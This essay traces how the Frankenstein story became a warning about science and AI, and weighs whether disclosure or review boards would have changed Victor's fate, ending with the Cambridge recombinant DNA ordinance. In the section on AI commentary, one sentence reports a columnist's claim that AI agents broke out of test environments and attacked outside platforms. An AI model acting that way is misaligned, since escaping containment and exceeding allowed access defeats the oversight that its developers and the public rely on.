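# The Frankenstein Analogy in Debates about Technology and AI

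## How the novel became a warning about science and machines

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) is about Victor Frankenstein, a student who assembles a being from dead bodies and brings him to life. The sight of the living creature, who never gets a name, horrifies Victor, and he runs away. Nearly everyone else who sees the creature shuns or attacks him, and he takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. Since the nineteenth century people have used the story to warn about science that runs ahead of its makers' control, and it is now a common comparison for artificial intelligence (AI). The Frankenstein analogy is an argument that reasons from what happens in the novel to what will or should happen with a real technology.

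Shelley's publisher printed about 500 copies of the novel in January 1818. The warning now named after the book comes at least as much from a play, a century of political speeches and cartoons, and a 1931 film as from the novel itself. Each retelling dropped part of the story and replaced it with something simpler.

### The stage and the politicians

On 28 July 1823 the English Opera House in London opened *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, a play by Richard Brinsley Peake. Peake made the creature mute, so T. P. Cooke, who played him, relied on gesture alone. The playbill printed a dash in place of the character's name. In the novel the creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a cottage wall, reads Milton, and then tells Victor his own history over six chapters at the centre of the book, accusing Victor of making him and leaving him. Peake's creature cannot make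 that accusation, but he still responds to music, so an audience could pity him.

Peake added a moral and put it in the title: *Presumption*, the sin of reaching for what belongs to God. When protesters called the play impious, the theatre advertised it as a lesson in what happens to people who pry too far into nature. Peake also gave Victor a frightened servant, Fritz, and had an avalanche bury Victor and the creature together. Shelley's Victor dies of exhaustion on a ship in the Arctic, which looks much less like divine punishment.

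Shelley herself contributed to this change, so it was not simply a corruption of the book by the theatre. She saw the play that August and enjoyed it, and her father arranged a second edition of the novel the same summer to profit from the interest. When she revised the text for the 1831 edition, she moved some way towards Peake's version. Her new introduction dwells on how frightful any human attempt to imitate the Creator's work would be. She also gave electricity more prominence. *The Horror that Haunts Science*, by the science journalist Jon Cohen, recounts that she named Luigi Galvani, who in 1780 had made a dead frog's legs twitch with an electrical charge, as one of her influences. Readers who see *Frankenstein* as a story of trespass can therefore cite Shelley's own views in 1831.

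Politicians took up the story within a year of the play. On 16 March 1824 George Canning, the British Foreign Secretary, argued in the House of Commons against the immediate emancipation of enslaved people in the West Indies. He said that freeing a man with an adult's strength and an untaught mind would be like raising up the creature of a recent romance, whose maker gives him a giant's body but cannot give him a sense of right and wrong, and recoils too late. This reverses Shelley's novel, in which the creature has a keen sense of right and wrong and loses his benevolence under ill-treatment. In Canning's version the creature lacks that sense from the start, so the danger lies in the creature himself and the remedy is to keep him in chains.

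Cartoonists reused that comparison for decades. *Punch* published an "Irish Frankenstein" in 1843, attacking Daniel O'Connell's campaign to repeal the union with Britain. Another, published in 1882 after the Phoenix Park murders in Dublin, showed the nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell as the maker who had lost control. In her novel *Mary Barton* (1848), Elizabeth Gaskell compared the uneducated poor to "Frankenstein", by which she meant the creature, an early case of giving the creature his maker's name. Like Canning, she denied him any knowledge of good and evil. But she also asked why the richer classes had made the poor what they were, and so kept the maker's guilt that Canning had dropped. Two readings of the story, one about a dangerous thing and one about a negligent maker, were therefore in public use before 1850.

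### The film of 1931

James Whale's *Frankenstein*, made for Universal with Boris Karloff as the creature, gave the first of these readings its lasting image. In the prologue, an actor steps in front of a curtain and warns the audience about a man of science who made a man without reckoning upon God. Victor becomes Henry, the son of a baron, and the creature growls but never speaks. Whale also added a cause for the creature's violence that is not in Shelley's novel. Henry's assistant, again called Fritz, goes to a medical school to steal a brain, drops the healthy one and takes another that a professor has just shown his students as the brain of a criminal.

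The stolen brain changes the argument of the story. In the novel, nearly everything depends on what Victor does after the creature wakes. But if the creature kills because its brain is faulty, nothing Henry does after it wakes can matter much, and the only mistakes are the choice of brain and the decision to build the creature at all.

In Whale's film, the creature's violence comes from cruelty and ignorance as well as a bad brain. Fritz torments the creature with a burning torch before it kills him. The creature drowns a little girl because it has watched her float flowers on a lake and expects her to float too. The popular image kept the bad brain, the bolts in the neck, and the villagers who hunt the creature with torches to a windmill.

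Not everyone took the film as a warning. According to *The Horror that Haunts Science*, Earl Bakken saw it in 1932, aged eight, and traced his interest in combining electricity with medicine to the film; he later founded Medtronic and developed the first transistorised cardiac pacemaker.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

In *Frankenstein's Footsteps* (1998), the historian of science Jon Turney traced the story's later history and called it "the governing myth of modern biology". Turney argued that once a culture knows a story well, a single cue brings the whole of it to mind. A journalist who writes "Frankenstein" above a report on embryos has told readers who the characters are, how the experiment will end and whom to blame, without arguing for any of it. The 1931 film suited this use well because it left behind a short version of the story.

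In vitro fertilisation (IVF) was an early test of the Frankenstein analogy. In 1969 Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported that they had fertilised human eggs outside the body, and the prospect of "test-tube babies" prompted many comparisons to Frankenstein. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, invoked the story again in 1976 against recombinant DNA research. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in 1978. Millions more have been born since, and hardly anyone now associates fertility clinics with Frankenstein. The analogy implied that IVF would produce a monstrous child but gave people no way to tell whether it would.

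The word "Frankenfood" comes from a letter about genetically engineered crops that Paul Lewis, a professor of English at Boston College, wrote to *The New York Times* in June 1992. The US Food and Drug Administration had shortly before decided to treat most of these crops like any other food. Lewis suggested that if scientists wanted to sell the public Frankenfood, it might be time for the villagers to light their torches and march on the castle. He expected readers to know the story from the films, which are the source of the baron, the castle and the marching villagers in his letter. In Shelley's novel, Victor is a student in rented rooms, and no villagers march on him.

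The word also completed a change that the criminal brain had begun, by removing from the story the maker's duties towards what he has made. Nobody can wrong or abandon a crop, so only the fear of an unnatural object remains. The prefix then spread to other things biologists were making. *The Horror that Haunts Science* lists Frankencells, Frankenswine and Frankendrugs, and counts more than 250 papers that explicitly mention Frankenstein in PubMed, the main catalogue of the life sciences. It also describes a 2014 medical essay that lists the label's targets: the cloning of Dolly the sheep, a bird-flu virus altered to infect mammals more easily, and the synthesis of an entire bacterial genome.

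Some scientists cheerfully use the name Frankenstein for anything assembled from parts, such as an enzyme fused to a carrier protein, or a "Frankenrig" of mixed bones for 3D animation. Craig Venter, a genomics pioneer who has been compared to Frankenstein for his work on artificial bacteria, owns a first edition of the novel and objects to how people use it. He told Cohen that the myth lasts because "fear is easy to sell", and that the people who sell it may do more damage than the inventions they attack. Experiments can test whether fear is easy to sell, but judging whether it does more damage than the inventions would require an accounting of lost benefits, which Venter did not offer. He also conceded that rewritten genomes could "contaminate the world", so he objects to the label without denying the hazard.

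### Machines, and an engineer's reply

Newspapers of the late 1820s and 1830s likened Charles Babbage's calculating engines to Frankenstein, according to Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame and the author of *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*. She made the claim in *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, a WBUR radio programme of October 2025, where she credited the finding to Shelley's biographer Miranda Seymour but did not name the newspapers. If the finding is right, people applied the comparison to computing almost as early as they applied it to politics. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek later told a machine version of the story in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", in which artificial workers rise up and destroy mankind.

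By the time Isaac Asimov began writing about robots, around 1940, he had read too many stories in which artificial beings turn on their makers. He called the public's expectation of this outcome the Frankenstein complex. The term implies that the fear is a habit of mind, which people bring to a machine before they know anything about how it works. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Asimov objected that the old stories left out the safeguards engineers build into their products. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and electric wires have insulation. He argued that robots, as manufactured products, would have safeguards too.

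Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, first stated in full in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. A robot must therefore refuse an order to kill, because human safety ranks above obedience, and it will walk into a fire to save someone, because its own survival ranks last. Unlike Shelley's creature, whose character forms from what happens to him, the robots are built with theirs, and no amount of neglect should be able to alter it.

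Asimov then spent much of his career writing about how such a scheme can go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots on a research station keep "rescuing" scientists from radiation that humans can stand for a while but that destroys a robot almost at once. The manufacturer therefore supplies some robots with a shortened First Law that omits the clause about inaction. Susan Calvin, the company's robopsychologist, realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then be free to let it fall. The company has kept the change secret because it expects an outcry. When an angry researcher tells one of the altered robots to get lost, it hides among 62 others that look the same, and when Calvin exposes it, it attacks her.

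The story does still have a creature that turns on its makers, but the reader knows exactly why. Someone deleted a clause for a reason, and someone else kept the deletion secret. This explains much more than the criminal brain does. The story also counts against Asimov's diagnosis, because the public he portrays as irrational would have been right to worry in this case.

Both traditions reached a legislature in 2017. On 16 February the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. Its first recital cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot as evidence that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. The recital draws no warning from the novel, and the resolution is a non-binding request for the European Commission to propose rules on matters such as liability and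 compulsory insurance. It therefore gives only limited support to critics of the comparison, who sometimes treat the recital as proof that fear of monsters drives European law. Parliament also took Asimov's Laws as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, on the ground that nobody can convert the Laws into machine code.

### Who uses the comparison for AI

People who apply the story to artificial intelligence draw three lessons from it: restraint (do not make the thing), oversight (do not let its makers work unchecked) and responsibility (do not walk away from what you have made). The restraint reading appeared in print soon after chatbots became popular. In April 2023, after Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in training new systems, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky likened the industry's leaders to Victor in a commentary for Project Syndicate.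 His opening shows how the creature's mistreatment gets lost when the story is shortened to a warning. In the first sentence he describes a creature "driven mad by human cruelty and isolation", and in the second he writes that the tale has come to stand for the danger and folly of giving machines human-like intelligence.

Guillermo del Toro's 2025 film put the cruelty back. His Victor is the son of an abusive father and passes the abuse on to the creature. Del Toro told NPR's *Fresh Air* that he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", since Victor creates blindly and ignores the consequences. On its own, the remark leans towards a call for restraint, but the plot is about responsibility. Shelley's Victor has no investor, but del Toro added a war profiteer who finances the experiments in the hope of immortality. This change makes the story look more like the AI industry,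 and commentators can then point to the resemblance.

In an American newspaper column in December 2025, Kelly McKinney (2025) drew on del Toro's film to argue that Victor's tragedy lies in abandoning what he conjured up, and applied the point to an AI that "no one truly controls". Nick Patricca (2026) drew the same lesson from the novel in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, writing that Victor's great failure was to walk away and adding, "We are Victor now". *Kim bu Frankenstein?*, a column in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, compares AI to a newborn that turns into whatever people feed it. Hunt similarly reads the novel as a study of child abuse and rejects the view that Shelley was against science.

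Responsibility can also mean liability, as it mostly does in a January 2026 Swissinfo feature on *Frankenstein*. In it, Sarah Marsh, a professor of English at Seton Hill University, asks whether a person hurt by a chatbot has been hurt by the chatbot, the company or themselves. By then, families had sued OpenAI over suicides, but no court had ruled. This version of the lesson doesn't depend on the machine having feelings, so it is much easier to apply to software than the language of parents and children.

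Two other articles assign roles from the story without drawing a clear moral. In *Is Halloween a time for Frankenstein?* (*The Mining Journal*, October 2026), the columnist Gary Franks recalls that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked outside platforms, then casts the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as Victor. This identifies who is to blame, but the lesson could still be restraint, oversight or responsibility. Franks starts from the film, which he calls a favourite, and dates the book to 1810. According to the summary of Luzzi's *AI's Frankenstein Moment* (*TIME*, 24 November 2026), the novel can help people understand and address AI, which is consistent with any of those three lessons.

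In Washington the analogy became an argument about regulation. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development, and other industry leaders endorsed the call. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told CNN the next day, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping; help us stop this" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*). Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026), a partisan but direct account of his position, says he is pressing for aggressive federal supervision. Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who works on AI risk, had made a similar case to WBUR a year earlier, asking for guardrails before anyone turns on the final switch.

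Vice President JD Vance answered the same appeal in the opposite way. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes him telling the developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He also demanded that they take responsibility by giving other companies the tools to defend themselves, but he rejected oversight by Washington or a world body. He treated the danger as possibly real, unlike President Trump, who had that week called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, as Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* reported, citing *The Guardian*.

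Gallego and Vance agreed on who Victor was and what he had made, but disagreed about what the government should do. The novel's plot could not have settled that question. Its closest parallel is a late scene, retold by Swissinfo, in which Victor, after several people close to him have died, asks a Geneva magistrate to bring the creature to justice. The magistrate is shaken by the story and answers that such a being is beyond his powers.

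## Would consultation or oversight have changed Victor's story?

By the time Victor tells anyone the full story of the creature, his youngest brother, his best friend, his wife and his father are dead, and a court has executed Justine Moritz, the family's servant, for a murder the creature committed. Many readers conclude that secrecy caused the disaster. In Baylor College of Medicine's *Frankenstein at 200*, Leah Fowler, who worked on health policy at the college, traces Victor's problems to his isolation. He builds the creature alone at the top of a house, tells nobody during his breakdown, keeps silent after his brother's murder, and starts on a second creature, again alone. Physics Today's *The lessons of Frankenstein* (2018) reports a narrower conclusion from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, that Victor's mistake was to work outside the community of scientists who could have assessed the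 risks. The literary scholar Michael Nicholson also stresses Victor's isolation from other scientists.

Victor learns from other experts before he starts work on each creature, but he never tells them what he wants the knowledge for. At the University of Ingolstadt he attends lectures, befriends Waldman, the professor of chemistry, and wins esteem by improving some chemical instruments. Before he starts on the second creature, he travels to England with letters of introduction to leading natural philosophers, because he needs their recent discoveries. More company alone would not have helped, so the argument from secrecy has to be about disclosing the purpose of the work.

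Disclosure could have led to consultation or oversight. Consultation means asking other people for their views on a project without giving them power over it. Oversight means review by people who have the information, independence and authority to change the project or stop it. If Victor had told a friend his plan and the friend had begged him to drop it, that would have been consultation, and Victor could still have carried on.

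### Victor's application form

Gary Harrison, an English professor, and William Gannon, a biologist and research ethics compliance officer, both at the University of New Mexico, imagined what oversight might have looked like. They wrote the application Victor would have sent to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts and can halt it. They dated the application 1 August 1790 and based it on the science of the time. The board is fictional. As *The Horror that Haunts Science* points out, no researcher faced ethical review in 1790.

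The application is titled "Electro-chemical Mechanisms of Animation". In it, Victor says he aims to reverse the processes of death by collecting human specimens and putting them together. ScienceBlog's *Frankenstein and the Institutional Review Board* lists what else he must supply: his hypotheses, study design, timetable and locations, and the risks and benefits he expects for the university, the community and science. He must also explain what problems might arise and how he will compensate the participant, protect the participant's privacy and allow the participant to withdraw.

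Victor promises that once the creature is alive, he will explain the study to him and let him choose whether to take part in further observation. If the creature has "diminished capacity", Victor will bring in a third party to act in his interest. These are substantial promises, since nobody speaks for the creature in the novel. But the consent covers only what happens after he wakes. Nobody can ask him beforehand whether he wants to exist, and Shelley put that complaint on her title page by quoting the lines from *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks his maker whether he requested to be made. The right to withdraw is also of little use to a subject with nowhere to go. In the novel, the creature's misery begins when he leaves Victor's lodgings on his first night.

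Harrison and Gannon conclude that if Victor had been required to submit such a proposal, the tragedy "may have been averted". He would have had to consider the consequences of the experiment and to acknowledge, "if not fulfill", his responsibilities to the creature. Their claim is mainly about how filling in a form would have affected Victor's thinking, and it leaves open whether he would have kept his promises. The novel gives the claim some support. While he works, Victor imagines a new species blessing him as its creator, but he never asks himself where its first member will live. A question about the participant's welfare would have raised the issue.

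Knowing one has a duty is a weak safeguard, however. When Victor meets the creature again on a glacier near Mont Blanc, he feels for the first time that a creator has duties towards what he has made. He promises the creature a mate, but later destroys her before she is finished. According to ScienceBlog, the mock proposal similarly acknowledges the moral problems but sometimes defers them.

In November 2019, a panel at the University of California, Santa Cruz, acted as the board and considered a proposal from Victor. Michael Chemers, a theatre scholar, sat on the panel with Nandini Bhattacharya, George Blumenthal, David Haussler and Jenny Reardon, and published the discussion in 2021. A note to the published text says that Victor assembles a new body rather than reviving a corpse, as he does in some of the films. That detail could determine whether a real board had authority over the experiment.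 US federal rules define a human subject as a living individual. The people whose remains Victor collects are dead, and the creature is not alive until the experiment has succeeded, so a board that read the rules literally could have told Victor that he did not need its permission.

Harrison and Gannon avoid this difficulty by treating the future creature as a participant from the start. That is sensible, but it goes beyond what the rules require. In a paper on brain organoids and chimaeras, quoted in *Science, politics, ethics and the pandemic*, Koplin and Massie argue more generally that scientists "cannot always rely on existing regulations" to anticipate the moral issues that new kinds of organisms raise.

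Davies (2004) argues in *Can Mary Shelley's Frankenstein be read as an early research ethics text?* that the novel is an early and balanced text on the ethics of research on human subjects, because it recognises what science could do for people and also gives reasons why Victor's experiment went wrong. Whether the novel also shows what would have prevented the disaster depends on the details of the plot.

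### Eight chances to tell someone

A decision point is a moment in the novel when Victor could have acted differently, given what he knew at the time. The table lists eight of them in order, with a judgment on whether telling someone would have changed what followed.

| Decision point | Who could have heard | What they could have known | Could they have acted? | Would the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
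| 1. Victor has found out how to give life and is choosing what to make | His professors, Waldman and Krempe; his father | The discovery and the plan, but not how the creature would behave | Yes: the professors could refuse equipment, and his father could stop his money | Possibly, though Waldman might have encouraged him |
| 2. He is building the creature | The same people | The creature's size and appearance; Victor's failing health | Yes: they could insist on a different design or a delay | Probably, if anyone inspected the work |
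| 3. The creature wakes and Victor runs away | His friend Henry Clerval, who arrives the next morning | A strong, speechless and so far harmless being is loose nearby | Yes: they could search for him | Probably, if the searchers did not attack him |
| 4. A court tries Justine for the murder of Victor's brother William | The court; Victor's family | Victor has seen another suspect near the scene | Yes: the court could delay or acquit | Possibly |
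| 5. The creature asks for a mate | Victor's family; Clerval | The creature's history, his crime and his terms | Partly: someone else could negotiate with him or offer him company | Uncertain |
| 6. Victor destroys the unfinished second creature | Clerval; scientists in Britain | The dangers of keeping the promise and of breaking it | Partly: they could suggest alternatives and take precautions | Possibly, at least for Clerval |
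| 7. Victor marries Elizabeth | Elizabeth; Victor's father | The creature has made a threat and named the night | Yes: they could postpone the wedding or guard her | Probably, for that night |
| 8. Victor goes to a magistrate in Geneva | The magistrate | Nearly everything, except where the creature is | Hardly | No |

Before the creature wakes, other people could have stopped the work fairly easily, but they had little reason to, since nothing had gone wrong. Inspecting the work could still have shown them something important. Victor makes the creature about eight feet tall because small parts are difficult and slow him down, so he chooses to make a being far stronger than himself to save time. A colleague could have questioned that choice without foreseeing murder, and Victor himself had considered starting with something simpler than a human being.

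The creature's face was also visible before he came to life. A Lawfare review of a 2018 edition of the novel points out that Victor had seen that the unfinished creature was ugly, yet still expected him to be beautiful once alive. Victor runs because the face horrifies him, so a visitor who told him the truth about it might have prepared him for the sight or made him stop the work.

Clerval arrives in Ingolstadt the morning after the creature wakes. Victor dreads letting him see the creature, finds the room empty, and tells him nothing. Clerval nurses Victor through a fever for several months, hears him rave about a monster, and comes to suspect that something terrible happened. If Victor had told him at the start, Clerval would have had a better chance than anyone else of getting the creature back, because the creature was still hiding in the forest near the town, could not speak and had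 hurt nobody. But it is unclear what a search party would have done on finding him, since villagers stone him when he wanders into their village soon afterwards. Telling people at this point would have helped only if they were willing to look after him.

### Justine's trial, the wedding and the magistrate

Justine's trial is the strongest case for disclosure. After Victor's young brother William is strangled outside Geneva, Victor visits the spot at night, sees the creature in a flash of lightning, and is at once certain that it is the murderer. The next morning he learns that the authorities have arrested Justine because another servant found in her pocket a miniature portrait that William had been wearing. Victor tells his father and his other brother that she is innocent and that he knows the murderer, but neither asks who it is. His father trusts the judges, and Victor, who cannot believe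 that a court will convict on circumstantial evidence, says no more.

Victor stays silent because he expects people to take his story for madness, especially after his long fever, and he doubts that anyone could catch a creature who climbs a nearly vertical mountainside. He thinks of confessing to the murder himself, but everyone knows he was away when it happened. These reasons suggest that disclosure might have failed, but not that it would have left Justine any worse off.

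Victor also had evidence beyond his own word. Clerval could have confirmed that he was raving about a monster long before the murder, and his apparatus was still in Ingolstadt. His best proof, his laboratory journal, was missing because it was in the pocket of the clothes the creature took when it left. Victor also couldn't have explained the portrait, since he learned only later that the creature had planted it on Justine. Her acquittal is therefore far from certain. But a court that could save her was already hearing the case, only Victor could give it another suspect, and he would mainly have risked his own reputation by trying.

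In the 1831 edition, Shelley made Victor's failure to confess more conspicuous. Victor pleads with the judges after the verdict, but gives up his planned confession when he hears their cold answers. Joey Eschrich, an editor of the essay collection that Physics Today reviewed, asks whether future scientists will be open about their failures or, like Victor, stay paralysed by fear until it is too late.

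Victor carefully considers the danger to the public only once. On a remote Scottish island, with the second creature half made, he worries that she may reject the bargain he struck before she existed. He also fears, according to Hektoen International, that the pair could found a race that might destroy mankind. He decides alone, in one evening, and tears the body apart while the first creature watches. A colleague might have asked whether the second creature had to be able to bear children. Someone might also have warned Clerval, who was travelling in Scotland and whom the first creature murders soon afterwards.

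After Victor destroys the creature's mate, the creature threatens to be with him on his wedding night. Victor writes to Elizabeth that he has a dreadful secret and promises to tell her the day after they marry. He assumes that the creature means to kill him, so that night he leaves her alone in their room while he searches the inn, and the creature kills her. Anyone who had heard the threat and knew that Victor had destroyed the creature's mate might have guessed that Elizabeth was the one in danger.

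Victor gives the Geneva magistrate a full account, with dates, but by then months have passed since the crimes and nobody knows where the creature has gone. If he had spoken at Justine's trial, he would have had less to tell, but the court had not yet decided her case.

### The crew that turned a ship round

The only project in the novel that affected people stop is Robert Walton's expedition to the North Pole. Walton is the explorer who takes Victor aboard and writes down his story. Ice traps his ship, and many of his men die. The sailors send a delegation to demand that he promise to turn south at once if the ice opens. Victor, who is dying in Walton's cabin, urges them to go on and be "more than men". Two days later Walton agrees to return.

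Keith Williams writes that Walton learns from Victor's tragic story the lesson that Victor cannot, and changes course in time to save his crew. In Shelley's text, the sailors deserve more of the credit. Walton had already heard Victor's story without offering to turn back. He gives way to the sailors because he will not lead unwilling men into danger, and he complains that cowardice and indecision have destroyed his hopes.

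Koepke argues in *Lessons from Frankenstein* that Walton's story and the creature's both stress the need to hear other voices. But the sailors also had leverage, because Walton could not sail the ship without them and so could not treat their demand as mere advice. They knew the danger firsthand, and while the ship was still stuck they asked him to promise to turn back if it got free, before open water could tempt him to press on. William and Justine could not do anything similar because neither of them knew about Victor's project.

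Stopping also means that Walton loses the discovery he had hoped to make, and the novel never shows whether the ship would have survived the journey north.

### Would a review board have been enough?

Review boards exist to protect research subjects, but the people the creature kills are bystanders. Under US rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. In the novel, though, the creature turns violent because people reject him, so a board that secured his care would probably have protected Victor's brother William too.

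That reply depends on believing the creature's account of himself. Lawfare reads the 1831 edition as making him evil because of his unnatural origin. If so, no plan for his care would have helped. That reading is doubtful, because in that edition too he says that misery made him a fiend. But the reply fails for any hazard that harms outsiders no matter how well the researchers treat their subject, such as a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

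The reviewers available in 1790 might also have disbelieved the plan or admired it, and Shelley's novel includes a professor of each kind. Krempe tells Victor that every minute he has spent on the alchemists is lost, and he would probably have called the application nonsense. He could then have refused it, or approved it without precautions because he thought the experiment could not work. A board with such doubts could have asked for a demonstration on a small animal first, which would also have been safer.

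It is harder to argue that consulting Waldman would have helped. He believes that the work of men of genius, even when misdirected, nearly always benefits mankind in the end, and he is happy to have gained a disciple. More evidence that Victor's method worked would only have made him more enthusiastic, so an oversight board would have needed someone with no stake in Victor's success.

A review board would have relied heavily on Victor's own statement of the risks, because applicants write that statement themselves. Harrison and Gannon have their Victor offer the creature an independent representative because they knew how the novel turns out. When Shelley's Victor begins, he prepares only for setbacks and for the chance that his work will be imperfect, so an honest list of risks from him might have contained nothing worse than failure. A form with fixed headings would help a little, because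 reviewers could see if he left one blank or filled it with something trivial. They would still have to press him on it, and refuse approval if he had no answer.

If they had refused, Victor could have packed his instruments and gone elsewhere, as he does when he sets up his second laboratory in a hut in the Orkneys. Leaving would have been harder the first time, when he was using Ingolstadt's dissecting room and Waldman had promised to let him use his machines. A refusal would therefore have delayed him, perhaps for a long time, but a board with no authority outside the university could not have stopped him if he was determined to continue.

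The question is also suspect because Shelley decided how the story would end, and she could as easily have written a board that approved Victor's plan. A letter replying to Davies, *Can Frankenstein be read as an early research ethics text?*, objects to the impression that Shelley was "ghost-writing for a future institutional review board". It suggests that her theme of overreaching was a largely unintended rebuke to the fame-seeking writers around her. Koepke is cautious for a different reason. She argues that the novel repeatedly casts doubt on its own account of what caused what, and so doesn't easily support the straightforward morals that people attach to it.

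Given these objections, the novel does not prove that review boards prevent disasters. But it can describe a mistake that readers had not thought of, such as choosing a dangerous design because it is quicker to build, and they can then look for that mistake in real projects. Only the records of real projects can show how often it happens and whether reviewers catch it.

### What oversight needs in order to work

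The decision points suggest five conditions. If any one of them had been missing, Victor's project could have got past a review board.

1. Reviewers need timely information, which means hearing about changes as well as the original plan. Victor decides on the creature's gigantic size only after he has settled on the project, and against his first intention. A board that had approved the first version would have missed the change unless he had to report it.

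2. They need competence in the part of the project that might fail. Ingolstadt's professors could have judged the chemistry. The experiment failed over how a being with an adult's strength and an infant's experience would learn to live among people, and a board of chemists might never have asked about that.

3. They need independence from the person they are reviewing. Clerval is kind and sensible, but he is also loyal, and he hides the seriousness of Victor's illness from the family to spare them worry. A friend like that makes a good person to consult and a poor inspector.

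4. They need the power to stop the work, including control over money, premises or materials, and some way to prevent the applicant from simply moving. This power can also block valuable research. Fowler doubts that Victor could have won a modern board's approval, and asks whether that means the experiment should never have taken place. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, call for a better balance between US boards and investigators. A board that can approve a project with conditions has a choice besides banning it or letting it run.

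5. Somebody must have duties that continue after approval. The creature causes no deaths until after he wakes, by which time a board that had only licensed the experiment would have closed the file. The approval would have had to name the person responsible for him, provide the money for his care, and oblige Victor to raise the alarm on the first morning, when he found the room empty.

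## What happened when real research was reviewed, hidden or disclosed late

In recombinant DNA research, biologists join genetic material from different organisms. Scientists and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, each reviewed this research in its first years. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend some of their own experiments, because a bacterium carrying foreign genes might infect people or spread outside the laboratory. In February 1975 participants at an international conference at Asilomar, in California, argued over how serious the danger was and agreed to hold back certain kinds of experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then wrote guidelines, released on 23 June 1976, that sorted experiments by hazard and set stricter containment for the more dangerous ones.

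Asilomar comes close to what Kevin Esvelt thought Victor lacked, a community of scientists able to assess the risks. Nobody there had legal power over anybody else, but the agreement could still restrain the work because the people making it would have done the experiments themselves, and because the NIH, though not a regulator, paid for much of the research. This reliance on the scientists themselves and on NIH money also limited the agreement. *One city's concern*, a newspaper report of February 1977, pointed out that the guidelines covered only the NIH's own scientists and university researchers with federal money, so a private company could ignore them. The scientists at Asilomar were also judging their own field.

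### The mayor and the review board

Harvard wanted to refit a laboratory for work at P3, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment. Some of its own biology faculty objected, according to the local news site Cambridge Day, and so did members of the public. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, already disliked the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He called a public hearing. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". At the hearing, held on the day the NIH released its guidelines, he spoke of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

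At a later meeting that summer, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards. The metaphor therefore helped to start a review, as did the biologists who had raised the alarm, although Vellucci himself wanted a ban.

City manager James L. Sullivan explained his choice of board members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. The dispute had begun among scientists, however, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists who had not already taken a side. He also saw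 a problem in letting scientists with a "self interest in experimentation" control it.

So he appointed residents of the city. The health commissioner chaired the group at first. The other members included an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who was a former mayor, a former councillor, and a nun who was secretary of a hospital's board. They were laymen in molecular biology, but several dealt with risk in their jobs. Science for the People counted nine members, none of them a research scientist. By January 1977 the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chair, and Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, counted eight members.

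Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Its members were to examine the NIH's containment methods, how anyone would check that laboratories complied, and what would happen in an accident such as a fire. They could ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans, and could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. They only advised the health commissioner and could not stop the research themselves. The council stopped it with a moratorium, which it extended while the board worked.

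The board sat from August to the end of the year. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Outside the hearings, one residents' group wrote to a local paper that death from an accident in nuclear testing would at least be swift and merciful, whereas death from DNA experiments might be lingering. Researchers set up counters in the street and showed city representatives their laboratories.

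The members agreed unanimously to let the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to The Harvard Crimson, they found that the work could be done safely. *One city's concern* reports a more guarded conclusion, that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages. The second account fits the recommendations better, since several of them are meant to detect whether something has escaped.

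### What the city enacted

On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge city council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* by nine votes to none. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, and added the board's own conditions. Each institution had to write a procedures manual and train all its laboratory staff. Its internal biohazards committee had to include a technicians' representative and at least one community member with no tie to the institution. Experiments at P3 had to use a host organism certified as EK2, a strain so weakened that it should not survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect any surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses among staff to the health commissioner. The city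 banned any experiment that the NIH rated too dangerous for P3 and EK2.

A permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the premises.

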